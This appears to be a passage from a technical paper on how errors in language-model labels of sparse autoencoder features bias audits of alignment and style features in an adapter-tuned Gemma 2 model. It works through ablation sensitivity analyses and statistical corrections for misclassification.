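A joint table would settle the question. It would show, for each combination of the labeller's two answers, how often the coder gave each combination of answers. The paper doesn't make clear whether the coder classified the same 300 features for both categories. If so, the table needs no further coding. If not, the coder would have to classify the features in each sample for the other category too.

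### Control variables with wrong labels

Auditors sometimes control for another property of the features when they compare categories. For example, alignment features might have larger effects only because many of them respond to conversation, and a preference dataset consists mostly of conversation. To control for this, the auditor could have the labeller mark which features are conversational, then compare alignment features with others separately within the conversational and non-conversational groups.

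Suppose conversational features have an effect of 5 and all others have an effect of 1, whether or not they concern alignment. Suppose also that 80% of alignment features are conversational, compared with 20% of the rest. The labeller identifies alignment perfectly but gets "conversational" wrong for 20% of features of each kind.

| Features compared | Alignment | Other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
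| All | 4.20 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| Truly conversational | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Truly not conversational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Labelled conversational | 4.76 | 3.00 | 1.76 |
| Labelled not conversational | 3.00 | 1.24 | 1.76 |

The control removes the false difference completely when the labels are correct, but only about a quarter of it when they are 80% accurate. The auditor is then still comparing different mixtures of conversational and non-conversational features. Among the features labelled conversational, nearly all the alignment features really are conversational, but only half of the other features are.

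Even if alignment features actually had effects 1 unit smaller than comparable features, the auditor would estimate their effects to be 0.76 units larger. A significance test would not reveal the error, because adding more features would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* describes the same problem in studies of diet, where imprecisely measured covariates can bias the main effect in any direction and invalidate the test.

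It is therefore safer to control for things that software can measure, such as how often a feature is active on the audit's own text. If the control has to come from the labeller, it needs a validation sample, just as the main category does.

### Errors related to a feature's effect

The labeller's mistakes can be related to a feature's effect even though the labeller never sees that effect, because the same property of the feature can influence both. For example, a feature that is active in many unrelated contexts may have a large effect and also a vague explanation that is hard to classify.

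Suppose there are 100 alignment features and 900 others. In each group, 10% of the features have an effect of 11 and the rest have an effect of 1, so both groups average 2. The labeller classifies all the weak features correctly, but it can't interpret the strong ones, so it labels them all "not-alignment-related".

Ten of the 1,000 labels are wrong. Precision is 100%, kappa is 0.94 and the attenuation factor is 0.99. But the features labelled alignment now have an average effect of 1.0 and the rest average 2.1, so the auditor concludes that alignment features have about half the effect of other features. The auditor can't detect this bias from the accuracy of the labels or the agreement score. A labeller that is allowed only two answers, as in the Gemma 2 audit, is especially likely to mislabel features in this way.

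This may be a problem in that audit. Ferrao and colleagues found that the adapter steered a small group of features orders of magnitude more often than most. Several of the features it amplified most strongly, such as "Legal terminology", "Document start indicators" and "Proper nouns (names, locations)", are hard to classify. Strong amplification makes it more likely that a feature has a large effect on the loss, but doesn't prove it.

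When effects are this uneven, one wrong label can greatly change a category's average effect. If 100 alignment features each have an effect of 1 and the labeller wrongly adds one feature with an effect of 200, the average rises from 1 to almost 3, even though precision is 99%. This can happen even if the labeller's mistakes are random. To guard against it, auditors can have humans code all of the most influential features and a random sample of the rest.

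Sorting features into categories can create differential error. The labeller will make most of its mistakes on features that are only partly about alignment. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* describes the same problem when researchers divide a continuous exposure into groups. People near a boundary are the most likely to be misclassified, and their risk is also close to that of the neighbouring group.

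When labelling errors fall only on borderline features with intermediate effects, the bias is milder than the formula predicts. For example, a category might have 100 members, 60 clear ones with an effect of 5 and 40 borderline ones with an effect of 3.5. There might also be 100 non-members, 60 clear ones with an effect of 1 and 40 borderline ones with an effect of 2.5. The true difference in mean effect is 2.8. If the labeller gets only half of the borderline features in each group wrong, the observed difference is 2.4. The attenuation factor is 0.6, so an auditor who divided by it would get 4.0, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

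Non-differential error usually biases a comparison towards the null, but small departures from non-differential error can be enough to reverse that direction. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which the error was nearly non-differential and bias towards the null was still not guaranteed.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues used Perspective, Google's tool for detecting toxic comments, to label 448,000 comments from news sites that people had also rated. The tool was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the comment mentioned racial or ethnic identity. This correlation was only 0.12. Even so, in a regression using the tool's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, while the same regression using human ratings showed no detectable relationship.

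An auditor who has measured the effects of individual features can check for differential error directly by comparing correctly and wrongly labelled features within each true category. The check has little power if there are few errors. In the sample for 2B alignment, the auditor would compare the effects of 27 members that the labeller found with those of 24 that it missed.

### One model as labeller and judge

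So far, software has measured the outcome. Some audits instead steer each feature and ask a language model to judge whether the output has become more honest. The judge can make mistakes too, and if its mistakes resemble the labeller's, the category and the outcome can appear associated when they are not.

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 features, of which 100 concern honesty and another 100 are verbal habits like feature 4127. Suppose also that steering never changes how honest the model's outputs are. The labeller puts the verbal habits under honesty. When the auditor amplifies them, the outputs fill up with "to be honest" and "frankly", and the judge rates those outputs as more honest. Steering therefore appears to work for 100 of the 200 features labelled honesty, or 50%, and for none of the other 800, so the auditor would wrongly report that honesty features control honesty.

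If the judge had made the same number of mistakes but spread them evenly, the rate would have been 10% in both groups and the auditor would have found no association. Correct labels alone would not have fixed the comparison, because all 100 of the judge's mistakes would then have been in the group of other features, making honesty features look worse than average.

Statisticians call such errors dependent. Let $Y$ now be the real change in the output and $R$ the judge's rating of it. The errors are independent if

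$$P(L, R \mid T, Y) = P(L \mid T, Y)\,P(R \mid T, Y)$$

Label and rating errors are independent if, once we know the true category and the real change, a mistake in the label doesn't make a mistake in the rating any more likely. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives an example where errors may not be independent, in which people report both their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, imagines a historian testing whether belief in powerful gods made societies more complex. Societies that kept better records would leave more evidence of both, which could suggest a causal link where none exists.

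Using a different model as the judge may help, but the two models can still make the same mistakes. The majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. If each model had caught a quarter of it and their errors had been independent, the vote would have caught only about 1%, so the models were probably catching and missing mostly the same items. A labeller and a judge do different tasks, so their errors may overlap less than this, but the same phrase could easily mislead both.

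The auditor can measure how often the labeller's and the judge's mistakes overlap by having people code both the features and a sample of the outputs. Suppose that, among features of one true category whose outputs show the same real change, the labeller and the judge are each wrong about 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about 1% of cases. A much higher figure would mean that the association between category and rating is partly an artefact.

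Researchers can also reduce the risk by not asking the judge about the concept under study. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, chose SAE features by hand from those that best predicted qualities such as civility, then steered those features to produce altered texts. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate only whether the texts were coherent and fluent. To measure how strongly a text expressed the feature, they compared the model's activations with the feature's direction, so no language model had to recognise the concept.

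Measuring success by training loss avoids dependent error. In the Gemma 2 audit, software calculated the loss from the probabilities that the model gave to preferred and rejected answers, so the labeller's mistakes could not affect that calculation. But the preferences came from a dataset scored by another model. If that model scored a confident tone as honesty, features for confident tone would reduce the loss. Labelling those features as alignment would then be a differential error, and the comparison would still be biased. Loss also measures success only on that dataset, so a claim about what people prefer would need ratings from people.

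## How wrong labels bias an ablation of a whole category

An auditor who ablates a whole category at once, as Ferrao and colleagues did, gets only one number, so the attenuation factor can't correct the result. The ablated set includes items that don't belong to the category and leaves out some that do.

### The rise in loss as a sum

Assume for now that effects add up, so that ablating a set raises the loss by the sum of what its features would do alone. Let $e_i$ be the rise from ablating feature $i$. The measured rise is then

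$$\Delta = \sum_{\text{members in the set}} e_i \;+ \sum_{\text{outsiders in the set}} e_i$$

Members that the labeller missed don't appear in the sum at all.

In the invented confusion matrix for 100 features, the auditor ablates the 25 features labeled as alignment, and the loss rises by 0.10. Fifteen of these are alignment features and ten are not, while five more alignment features are missed and stay on. If ablating each alignment feature raises the loss by 0.002 and ablating each non-alignment feature raises it by 0.007, the alignment features account for 0.03 of the rise and the others for 0.07. The average rise per ablated feature is 0.004, twice the true figure for alignment features. Ablating all 20 alignment features and nothing else would raise the loss by only 0.04.

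To correct loss per feature, the auditor needs two shares besides precision $p$ and recall $r$. Let $\pi$ be the share of the rise that true members supply, and $\rho$ the share of the whole category's effect that lies inside the ablated set. These are precision and recall with each feature weighted by its influence. The members in the set supply $\pi\Delta$, so the full category would supply $\pi\Delta/\rho$. A set of $n$ features contains $pn$ members, so the full category has $pn/r$. Dividing one by the other gives

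$$\text{true loss per feature} = \frac{\Delta}{n} \times \frac{\pi}{p} \times \frac{r}{\rho}$$

In the example, $\pi$ is 0.3, $p$ is 0.6, and $r$ and $\rho$ are both 0.75, so the correction halves the value from 0.004 to 0.002. The confusion matrix gives $p$ and $r$ but not $\pi$ and $\rho$, so any correction based on the matrix alone has to assume values for the latter two.

### The sensitivity analysis in the Gemma 2 audit

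These are the audit's measurements, with each rise calculated from the published losses:

| Model | Ablated set | Features | Rise in loss | Loss per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Alignment | 11,143 | 0.05 | 0.0000045 |
| 2B | Style | 15,391 | 2.54 | 0.000165 |
| 9B | Alignment | 2,920 | 0.21 | 0.000072 |
| 9B | Style | 1,889 | 0.75 | 0.000397 |

Loss per feature is 36.8 times as high for style as for alignment in the smaller model, and 5.5 times as high in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues asked whether label errors could explain these ratios. In what they call a worst-case scenario, outsiders contribute nothing to the loss, so true members supply the whole rise and the auditor should divide it by the number of true members. In the formula, $\pi$ is 1 and $\rho$ equals $r$, so each loss per feature goes up by a factor of $1/p$. Precision is lower for alignment than for style,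 so alignment gains more and the ratio falls:

$$36.8 \times \frac{0.551}{0.932} = 21.7$$

For the larger model, the published ratio falls from 4.83 to 3.11. The 4.83 doesn't match the audit's main results, which imply 5.5. Rounding can't explain the difference, because losses rounded to two decimals allow only ratios from about 5.3 to 5.8. Applied to 5.5, the same correction gives 3.6, so in this case the wrong starting figure made the audit look slightly weaker than it was.

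Rounding matters more for the smaller model. An alignment rise of 0.05 could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06, which puts the uncorrected ratio somewhere between 31 and 46, so "nearly 37 times" is too precise.

### Less favourable assumptions

The published scenario isn't the worst case, because it assumes that outsiders in both the style and alignment sets have no effect, which raises both figures. If the outsiders in the style set instead have the same average effect as the rest of that set, the style figure needs no correction. Correcting only the alignment count gives ratios of 20.3 and 2.9.

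The scenario also leaves out style features that the labeller missed. The larger model's SAE has about 16,400 features, of which the labeller called 1,889 style. At 82% precision, about 1,550 of those are style by the coder's standard. In the validation sample, the coder also found style in 44 of the 272 features that the labeller had not called style. At that rate, the labeller missed about 2,350 style features across the SAE. The ablation therefore covered about 1,550 of some 3,900 style features, or 40%. Allowing for sampling error in the missed share, the figure could be from a third to a half.

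If the missed style features have as much effect as the ones the labeller found, the average loss per style feature doesn't change, although the total effect of style is much larger than 0.75. But the labeller may have found the obvious style features and missed the marginal ones. If the missed features have no effect, the average loss per style feature falls by 60%.

| Assumption | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
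|---|---|---|
| All labels are correct | 36.8 | 5.5 |
| Outsiders have no effect in either set | 21.7 | 3.6 |
| Outsiders have no effect in the alignment set and an average effect in the style set | 20.3 | 2.9 |
| As in the row above, and missed style features have no effect | 14.6 | 1.2 |

The last row is still based on the assumption that missed alignment features are as influential as the ones the labeller found. In the larger model, the missed features would need to be only about 1.6 times as influential as the found ones for the alignment and style results to be equal. The smaller model's result is much more robust to such assumptions.

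Missed features also affect the audit's follow-up experiment, in which Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that couldn't steer any feature labelled style. For the smaller model, the new adapter's loss was 3.90, compared with 2.58 for the original. For the larger model, it was 2.62 compared with 2.46, so removing the features labelled style made little difference. This may be because the larger model depends less on style, or because the new adapter could still steer about 2,350 style features that the labeller had missed.

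Even the last row of the table depends on assumptions about outsiders in the style set. At 93% precision, the smaller model's style set contains about 1,040 of them. They would supply half of the 2.54 rise if their average effect were about seven times that of the whole set, which the confusion matrix doesn't rule out.

An outsider's effect could also be negative. The adapter learned to reduce the loss overall, but some of its adjustments may increase it, and ablating those would lower the loss. The alignment rise of 0.05 could then be the sum of 0.30 from true members and −0.25 from outsiders. Because outsiders' effects could have either sign, setting their contribution to zero would give neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true members' contribution.

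### Style features in the alignment set

Ferrao and colleagues can fairly reply that the most likely error is the opposite one, with style features mislabeled as alignment features. Suppose just 2% of the smaller model's alignment set, or 223 features, are really style features with the average effect of the style set. They would account for $223 \times 0.000165 \approx 0.04$ of the 0.05 rise. Moving them to the right category would leave alignment with almost no effect, so the gap would widen.

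The same arithmetic limits how many such features there can be. About 300 style features of average effect would account for the entire 0.05, and the alignment set has about 5,000 outsiders. So unless some effects are negative, nearly all of those outsiders either aren't style features or have much less effect than the average style feature. The reply is weaker for the larger model, where 2% contamination would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.21 rise.

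The weak point of this argument is its reliance on an average. If a few features produce most of the style effect, a typical style feature does almost nothing, and having 223 of them in the alignment set would barely matter. The direction of the bias would then depend on which category the labeller assigned those few features to.

### Why a few features can decide the result

There is good reason to expect such concentration. Ferrao and colleagues found that the adapter relies heavily on a small group of features within each category, as it does overall. Delisle and Tan (2026) provide more general evidence in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on ten language models and ablated features one at a time. About 1% of the features, which jointly rebuild one dominant direction in the activations, had between 2 and 66 times their proportionate share of the total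 effect. The Gemma 2 models had the lowest values, so the adapter's own steering pattern is the stronger evidence for this audit.

Let $w_i$ be feature $i$'s share of the set's total effect, and assume that all effects are positive. Random label errors average out as they would in a set of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally influential features. Suppose ten of the 15,391 style features supply 5% of the effect each and the others share the remaining half. Then $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 40. If 6.8% of labels are wrong at random, the share of the effect that comes from outsiders has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 if all features had equal effects. And as the previous section explained, errors on influential features may well not be random.

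A uniform validation sample provides very little information about those ten features. A random sample of 300 from about 65,500 has less than a 5% chance of including any of them. Even if the labeller had misclassified all ten, the measured precision would most likely still be 93%.

The "Legal terminology" feature discussed earlier may be a real example. Ferrao and colleagues list the five features that the adapter steered most strongly in each of three sample answers from the smaller model. The same five appear each time, with the legal feature first. None of them appears in the published lists for the new adapter that couldn't steer style features. We would see this if the labeller had classed all five as style, including the legal feature, which the prompt's rules exclude from that category. But the new adapter might have settled on different features anyway, and the paper doesn't give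 individual labels. If the legal feature was labelled as style, its label matters more than those of thousands of features that the adapter seldom steers.

An auditor can check this with little work. The adapter's output shows how often and how strongly it steers each feature, which gives a rough ranking by influence. Single ablations can then refine the estimates for the highest-ranked features. If coders check features drawn with probability proportional to estimated influence, the share they confirm is a direct estimate of $\pi$, though it is only as good as the influence estimates.

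### When effects do not add

The audit's own results show that the additive assumption fails. Ablating both categories together raised the loss by more than the two separate rises combined:

| Model | Alignment alone | Style alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.05 | 2.54 | 2.59 | 2.87 |
| 9B | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.64 |

The effect of ablating a category therefore depends on what else is ablated. In the smaller model, the effect of ablating alignment is 0.05 when the style adjustments are intact and 0.33 when they are also ablated. In the larger model, it rises from 0.21 to 0.89. If the auditor measured each category after ablating the other, the style-to-alignment ratio would be 6.2 for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one, with the same labels. For the smaller model, this choice changes the ratio more than any of the label corrections in the earlier table.

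Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the interaction reflects entangled representations of style and alignment. Some of the interaction could come from the shape of the loss. For each pair of answers, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the strength of the model's preference for the better answer minus a target margin. Suppose $z$ is 2 and each ablation lowers it by 2. Either ablation alone raises the loss by 0.57. If their effects on $z$ add, the two together lower $z$ by 4 and raise the loss by 2.00, which is more than the sum of the separate increases.

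*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the effect of replacing the outputs of several model components at once. This joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. The smaller model's style set has about 118 million pairs alone, so nobody can measure all of these terms.

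Because features interact, missing one can bias an ablation by more than that feature's own effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model choose the right name to complete a sentence. Ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. If a labeller had put the backups in a different category, an auditor who ablated only the category containing the three heads would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

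A missed feature can also make a category look more important than it is. Delisle and Tan found that the influential features in their SAEs partly cancel each other out, so removing one does damage by leaving the others unbalanced. Ablating half of such a group could do more harm than ablating all of it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a similar effect with attention heads. On the same kind of name task in GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

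The type of component also doesn't determine whether a joint effect will be larger or smaller than the sum of the individual effects. *Accordion* (2026) tested a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing three adjacent repetitions together produced 15% to 33% of the sum of their individual effects, while removing three that were spaced apart produced 96% to 103%. An auditor therefore has to rerun an ablation with different labels to find out how they would change its result.

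### Redrawing the categories

Epidemiologists handle this with probabilistic bias analysis. *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer* describes the steps for a study in which some people misreport whether they drink. The researchers keep or change each person's reported answer at random, based on the estimated probability that it is right. They rerun the statistical model on the resulting data, repeat both steps many times, and report the median result with the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

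For an audit, one round would look like this:

1. Draw a precision and a negative predictive value for each category, to reflect the limited size of the validation sample. For 2B alignment, the coder confirmed 27 labels and rejected 22, so precision could come from a Beta(28, 23) distribution, which mostly lies between 0.41 and 0.68.
2. Keep each labelled feature in the category with probability equal to the precision. Add each unlabelled feature with probability one minus the negative predictive value. Features with a human code keep that code.
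3. Ablate the redrawn set on the same inputs as before and record the rise in loss.

In the third step, the epidemiologists studying drinking only need to reanalyse data they already have, but the auditor has to run the model again, because the labels determine what to switch off. The model doesn't need retraining, so a few hundred rounds should usually be feasible. If labelling errors can move members between categories, the auditor should redraw those categories together, using a table of how often the labeller confuses each pair.

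The simple version has a serious flaw, however, because it mixes the groups further. For 2B alignment, a typical redrawn set would keep about 6,100 of the labelled features and add about 5,200 of the others, both chosen without regard to their effects. In the previous section's example, alignment features had an average effect of 3 and others 1, and wrong labels shrank the difference from 2 to 1.07. Redrawing with one precision for all labelled features and one negative predictive value for the rest would shrink it again, to 0.67. The redraws would show how much the result depends on exactly which features are in the set, but their average would be a worse estimate than the original.

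The drinking study avoids this by using separate probabilities for women with and without cancer. *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood* likewise redraws people's income group separately for each outcome. An auditor can similarly divide features into bands by influence and estimate the error rates within each band. The top band should be small enough for coders to check every feature in it, so that the redraws don't randomly relabel the most influential features. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* runs its analysis both with errors unrelated to the outcome and with errors that depend on it. An audit that did the same would show how much its results depend on which assumption is used.

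If the rises in loss fall into two clusters, one feature or a small group of features probably accounts for the difference. The auditor can find it by comparing the sets in one cluster with those in the other.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides a statistical framework that suits repeated ablations. The auditor states in advance which distribution of interventions the claim is about, which here is defined by the rule for redrawing sets, and estimates the average result over that distribution. Auditors comparing two categories should use the same inputs for both in every round, since paired differences usually vary less. Ordinary confidence intervals don't remain valid when auditors check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer looks clear. The framework supplies intervals that do, but they require outcomes with fixed limits, so auditors would first need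 to cap a loss.

### Random sets matched for size and activity

Redrawing shows how sensitive the result is to the labels, but not whether the category has more effect than an arbitrary set of features would. Loss per feature is meant to make that comparison fair by adjusting for the size of the category. But features also differ greatly in how active they are, and removing one that the adapter never uses can't affect the loss.

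A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The adapter steers about 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues also report how category shares under the adapter differ from those in the unmodified model. If the shares under the adapter describe its own output, it steers about 47 style features and 12 alignment features per token in the smaller model, and about 24 style features and 5 alignment features in the larger one. Dividing the rise in loss by these numbers instead of by category size gives a style-to-alignment ratio of about 13 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger one. By this measure, each alignment adjustment in the larger model matters slightly more than each style adjustment.

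Researchers can use loss per feature to study the features in a category, or loss per active feature to study the adjustments that the adapter makes. Both measures are valid, but a claim that the adapter relies "disproportionately" on style is incomplete unless the denominator is specified.

Random control sets make the comparison more direct if they match the category in activity as well as size. Many studies match only on size, including *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) and the storytelling study by Liu and colleagues. Most SAE features are rarely active, so ablating a random set of the same size will often have very little effect, and ablating almost any active category will have a larger one.

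Hoang and colleagues used stricter controls when they tested features involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in a prompt. For each set of features they tested, they drew 20 control sets of the same size with similar activation frequency and average strength. In one test, ablating nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the controls left it at 93.6% on average. In another, ablating the selected features lowered accuracy to 95.7%, while ablating the controls lowered it to 98.3%. The second effect is small, but it is still large compared with the variation among the controls.

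Matching features one by one involves a trade-off between how close the matches are and how many features are kept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation (2026)* pairs each feature of interest with one of similar activation frequency and drops features that have no close enough partner. When partners could differ by at most 5 percentile points, 55% of the pairs were kept and the two groups had almost the same frequency. With a limit of 20 points, 86% were kept but the match was looser. In an audit, the dropped features may well be the most active ones, which are also the most likely to matter.

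For the Gemma 2 audit, the auditor should match features on how often and how strongly the adapter steers them, since the ablation removes those adjustments. In the smaller model, the full style set may have no match. Its features account for roughly half of all SAE activation on three benchmarks, and apparently make up about half of the features the adapter steers. The other 50,000 features combined are only about as active as the style set, so no 15,391 of them could equal it. The auditor could instead draw a few hundred style features at a time and compare each draw with a matched set from outside the category, excluding and reporting any features that have no match.

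Wrong labels also affect these controls. Sets drawn from outside the larger model's style category would contain about 16% missed style features, and more if the missed ones are unusually active. This would normally make the category look less distinctive than it is. If each round redraws the category and then chooses controls from the remaining features, the comparison accounts for label uncertainty in both the category and the controls.

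## Correcting estimates with a human-coded sample

An auditor can use the validation sample to correct an estimate as well as to measure the labeller's errors. Few researchers make this correction. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used automatic text classification and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one study corrected its results.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) criticises a similar habit in studies that replace human participants with language models. Researchers show that a model's answers match people's in one setting, then use its answers in another without adjustment. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a match can't rule out systematic bias, but that combining the model's answers with a human sample can remove that bias under explicit assumptions. The Gemma 2 audit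 is similar to the uncorrected studies in that it reports moderate agreement and then uses the labels as they are.

### Choosing which features to code

Most corrections require the auditor to choose features for human coding at random, with a known probability for each. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) allows that probability to depend on anything the auditor already knows about a feature, such as its label or its effect, but it can't be zero. Each coded feature then gets a weight of one divided by its probability, so a feature with a one-in-fifty chance of being chosen stands for fifty features.

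Giving features unequal chances of being selected for coding lets the auditor concentrate on the ones that matter most. In an earlier example, 100 alignment features and 900 others had the same average effect of 2, but the labeller put every feature with a strong effect under "other", including ten alignment features. A uniform sample of 300 would contain about three of those ten. If the auditor instead codes all 100 strong features and a random 200 of the 900 weak ones, the sample includes all ten, and the standard error of the difference between the two groups falls from about 0.5 to about 0.2. The auditor then weights each strong feature by 1 and each weak one by 4.5. Without these weights, both groups would seem to have an average effect of 4.3 instead of 2.

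Rare categories also need extra coding, and it is easy to forget to weight the results afterward. Suppose an auditor checks the style labels for the larger Gemma 2 model by coding 150 features with the label and 150 without it. At the error rates in the published matrix, the coder would find about 123 style features in the first group and 24 in the second. Recall would appear to be 123 out of 147, or 84%. But the first group represents 1,889 features and the second about 14,500, and weighting by those sizes lowers recall to 40%. Precision and negative predictive value don't need these weights, because each is calculated within one group.

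Coders should see neither the label nor the measured effect. If they know that a feature has a large effect, they may decide doubtful cases differently, and every correction below would carry that bias into the result. Features with large and small effects should be shuffled together, since separate batches would reveal which are which. Features that coders can't classify have to stay in the sample under a separate code. Dropping them would leave only the features that are easy to classify, and no weighting could correct for that.

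### The share of style features in the larger model

The labeller classified 1,889 of the larger model's 16,384 features (11.5%) as style. The true share must be higher, because the labeller missed 44 of the 67 style features in the validation sample.

One correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, works backwards from recall $r$ and specificity $s$. If the true share is $\theta$, the labeller should give the label to a share

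$$\ell = r\theta + (1-s)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\ell - (1-s)}{r + s - 1}$$

With more than two categories, the same step requires inverting the confusion matrix. Here $r$ is 23/67, or 0.343, and $s$ is 228/233, or 0.979, so

$$\theta = \frac{0.115 - 0.021}{0.322} \approx 0.29$$

An alternative uses the predictive values directly. Of the features with the label, 82.1% are style, and of those without it, 16.2% are:

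$$\theta = 0.115 \times 0.821 + 0.885 \times 0.162 \approx 0.24$$

Both calculations use the same 300 features, but their results differ by five percentage points, or almost 900 features. The gap comes from sampling noise. The labeller classified 11.5% of all features as style but only 9.3% of those in the sample, and a difference that large would arise by chance in about one random sample in four.

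Each method adjusts for the gap differently. The coder found 22.3% style in the sample, and every estimate here equals that figure plus some multiple $k$ of the 2.2-point gap:

| Method | $k$ | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human codes alone | 0 | 22.3% | 17.6% to 27.0% |
| Predictive values | 0.66 | 23.8% | 19.6% to 28.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 24.5% | 20.2% to 28.9% |
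| Matrix inversion | 3.1 | 29.2% | 18.1% to 40.2% |

Matrix inversion attributes the shortage of labels to the sample containing too few style features by chance. Because the labeller finds only about a third of these features, the method counts each missing label as roughly three missing features. This step mostly adds noise, since the coder had already counted the style features in the sample. Prediction-powered inference, described in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), subtracts the labeller's average error in the sample from the labelled share and needs no estimate of recall or specificity.

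Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, call the predictive-value method the calibration estimator. They cite a proof by Kloos and colleagues that this estimator always has a smaller mean squared error than matrix inversion when the sample is random. The best estimate for the Gemma 2 audit is therefore about 24%.

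Matrix inversion is more useful when the auditor wants to reuse an old validation sample on a new set of features, because recall and specificity may carry over to a set with a different share of style features, but predictive values won't. Meertens and colleagues show that if recall and specificity are both 80% and the true share rises by 10 points, the predictive-value estimate misses at least 6.4 of those points, however large the old sample was. But matrix inversion can give impossible estimates. If the labeller had classed only 1% of features as style, the formula above would put the true share at about −4%.

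### A difference in mean effects

In a comparison between categories, the label is a predictor and the effect of ablating each feature is the outcome, so regression calibration corrects the estimate for misclassified labels.

Suppose an auditor has ablated 2,000 features one at a time. The labeller called 500 of them alignment, and a coder classified a random 400, with the same error rates as in the invented confusion matrix for 100 features. Alignment features have an average effect of 3 units and others 1, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group. The correction has three steps:

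1. In the coded sample, find the share of alignment features among those with the label (60%) and those without it (6.7%).
2. Replace every label with the matching share, so that each feature has the value 0.6 or 0.067.
3. Regress the effects on these values.

The observed difference of 1.07 now corresponds to a step of 0.533 instead of 1, so the slope is 2.0. With one yes-or-no predictor, this correction is the same as dividing the observed difference by the attenuation factor.

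| Estimate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Labels as they are, 2,000 features | 1.07 | 0.65 to 1.48 |
| Regression calibration | 2.00 | 1.14 to 2.86 |
| Human codes alone, 400 features | 2.00 | 1.02 to 2.98 |

The corrected interval is about twice as wide as the uncorrected one, which doesn't contain the true value. Most of the extra width comes from dividing by the factor, which magnifies the noise along with the difference, and the rest comes from uncertainty about the factor itself.

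In this example, the 1,600 features without human codes barely improve the estimate. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend trying the human codes alone first, and using automatic labels only if the result is too imprecise. An auditor with individual effects for 400 coded features may already have a precise enough estimate.

Regression calibration assumes non-differential error. *Adjusting for misclassification of an exposure in an individual participant data meta-analysis* (2021) explains that the method can't handle differential error because it ignores the outcome when estimating the true category. Regression calibration is also somewhat biased when the outcome is itself a category and the auditor uses logistic regression.

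MC-SIMEX, which Küchenhoff and colleagues introduced in 2006, reaches a similar correction by adding errors. The auditor uses the labeller's known error rates to corrupt the labels further, measures how the result changes, and extrapolates back to labels with no errors. In the example, the difference is 1.07 with the original labels, 0.62 after one extra round of errors, and 0.37 after two. The corrected estimate depends on the curve used to extrapolate. A quadratic through these three points gives 1.72 for error-free labels, and a quadratic through their logarithms gives 1.91, compared with a true value of 2.

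MC-SIMEX can correct a misclassified predictor or outcome in almost any analysis. It needs only the error rates, but in its usual form it assumes that errors depend only on the true category. TeBlunthuis and colleagues consider this kind of method more complicated than necessary when human codes are available.

### When errors depend on the effect

The example with ten mislabelled strong features shows how regression calibration fails. Only ten of the 910 features labelled "other" concern alignment, so regression calibration assigns each of the 910 the value 0.011. The corrected estimate is that alignment features have effects 1.1 units below those of the rest, although the true difference is zero.

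A better correction estimates the true category from both the label and the effect. Of the features labelled "other", 10% of those with strong effects concern alignment, compared with none of those with weak effects.

Multiple imputation uses this information by filling in the missing human codes:

1. Fit a model to the coded sample that predicts the human code from the label, the effect and any other known properties.
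2. For each uncoded feature, draw a category at random according to the model.
3. Calculate the difference in mean effects from the completed data.
4. Repeat many times, average the results, and add the variation between repetitions to the ordinary sampling variance.

The result depends on the model in the first step. Kluger and colleagues cite experiments in which multiple imputation's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

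The likelihood method of TeBlunthuis and colleagues avoids random draws. Let $t$ be the true category, $L$ the label and $e$ the effect. The probability of what the auditor observes for an uncoded feature is

$$P(e, L) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,P(e \mid t)\,P(L \mid e, t)$$

The sum covers both possible categories. The first factor is the category's share, the second describes the effects in that category, and the third is a model of the labeller's errors. For coded features, $t$ is known, so the sum has only one term. Software then finds the parameter values, including the difference in mean effects, that make the observed data most probable. Because the error model includes $e$, the errors may depend on the effect. If the outcome is misclassified instead, a similar formula sums over its possible values.

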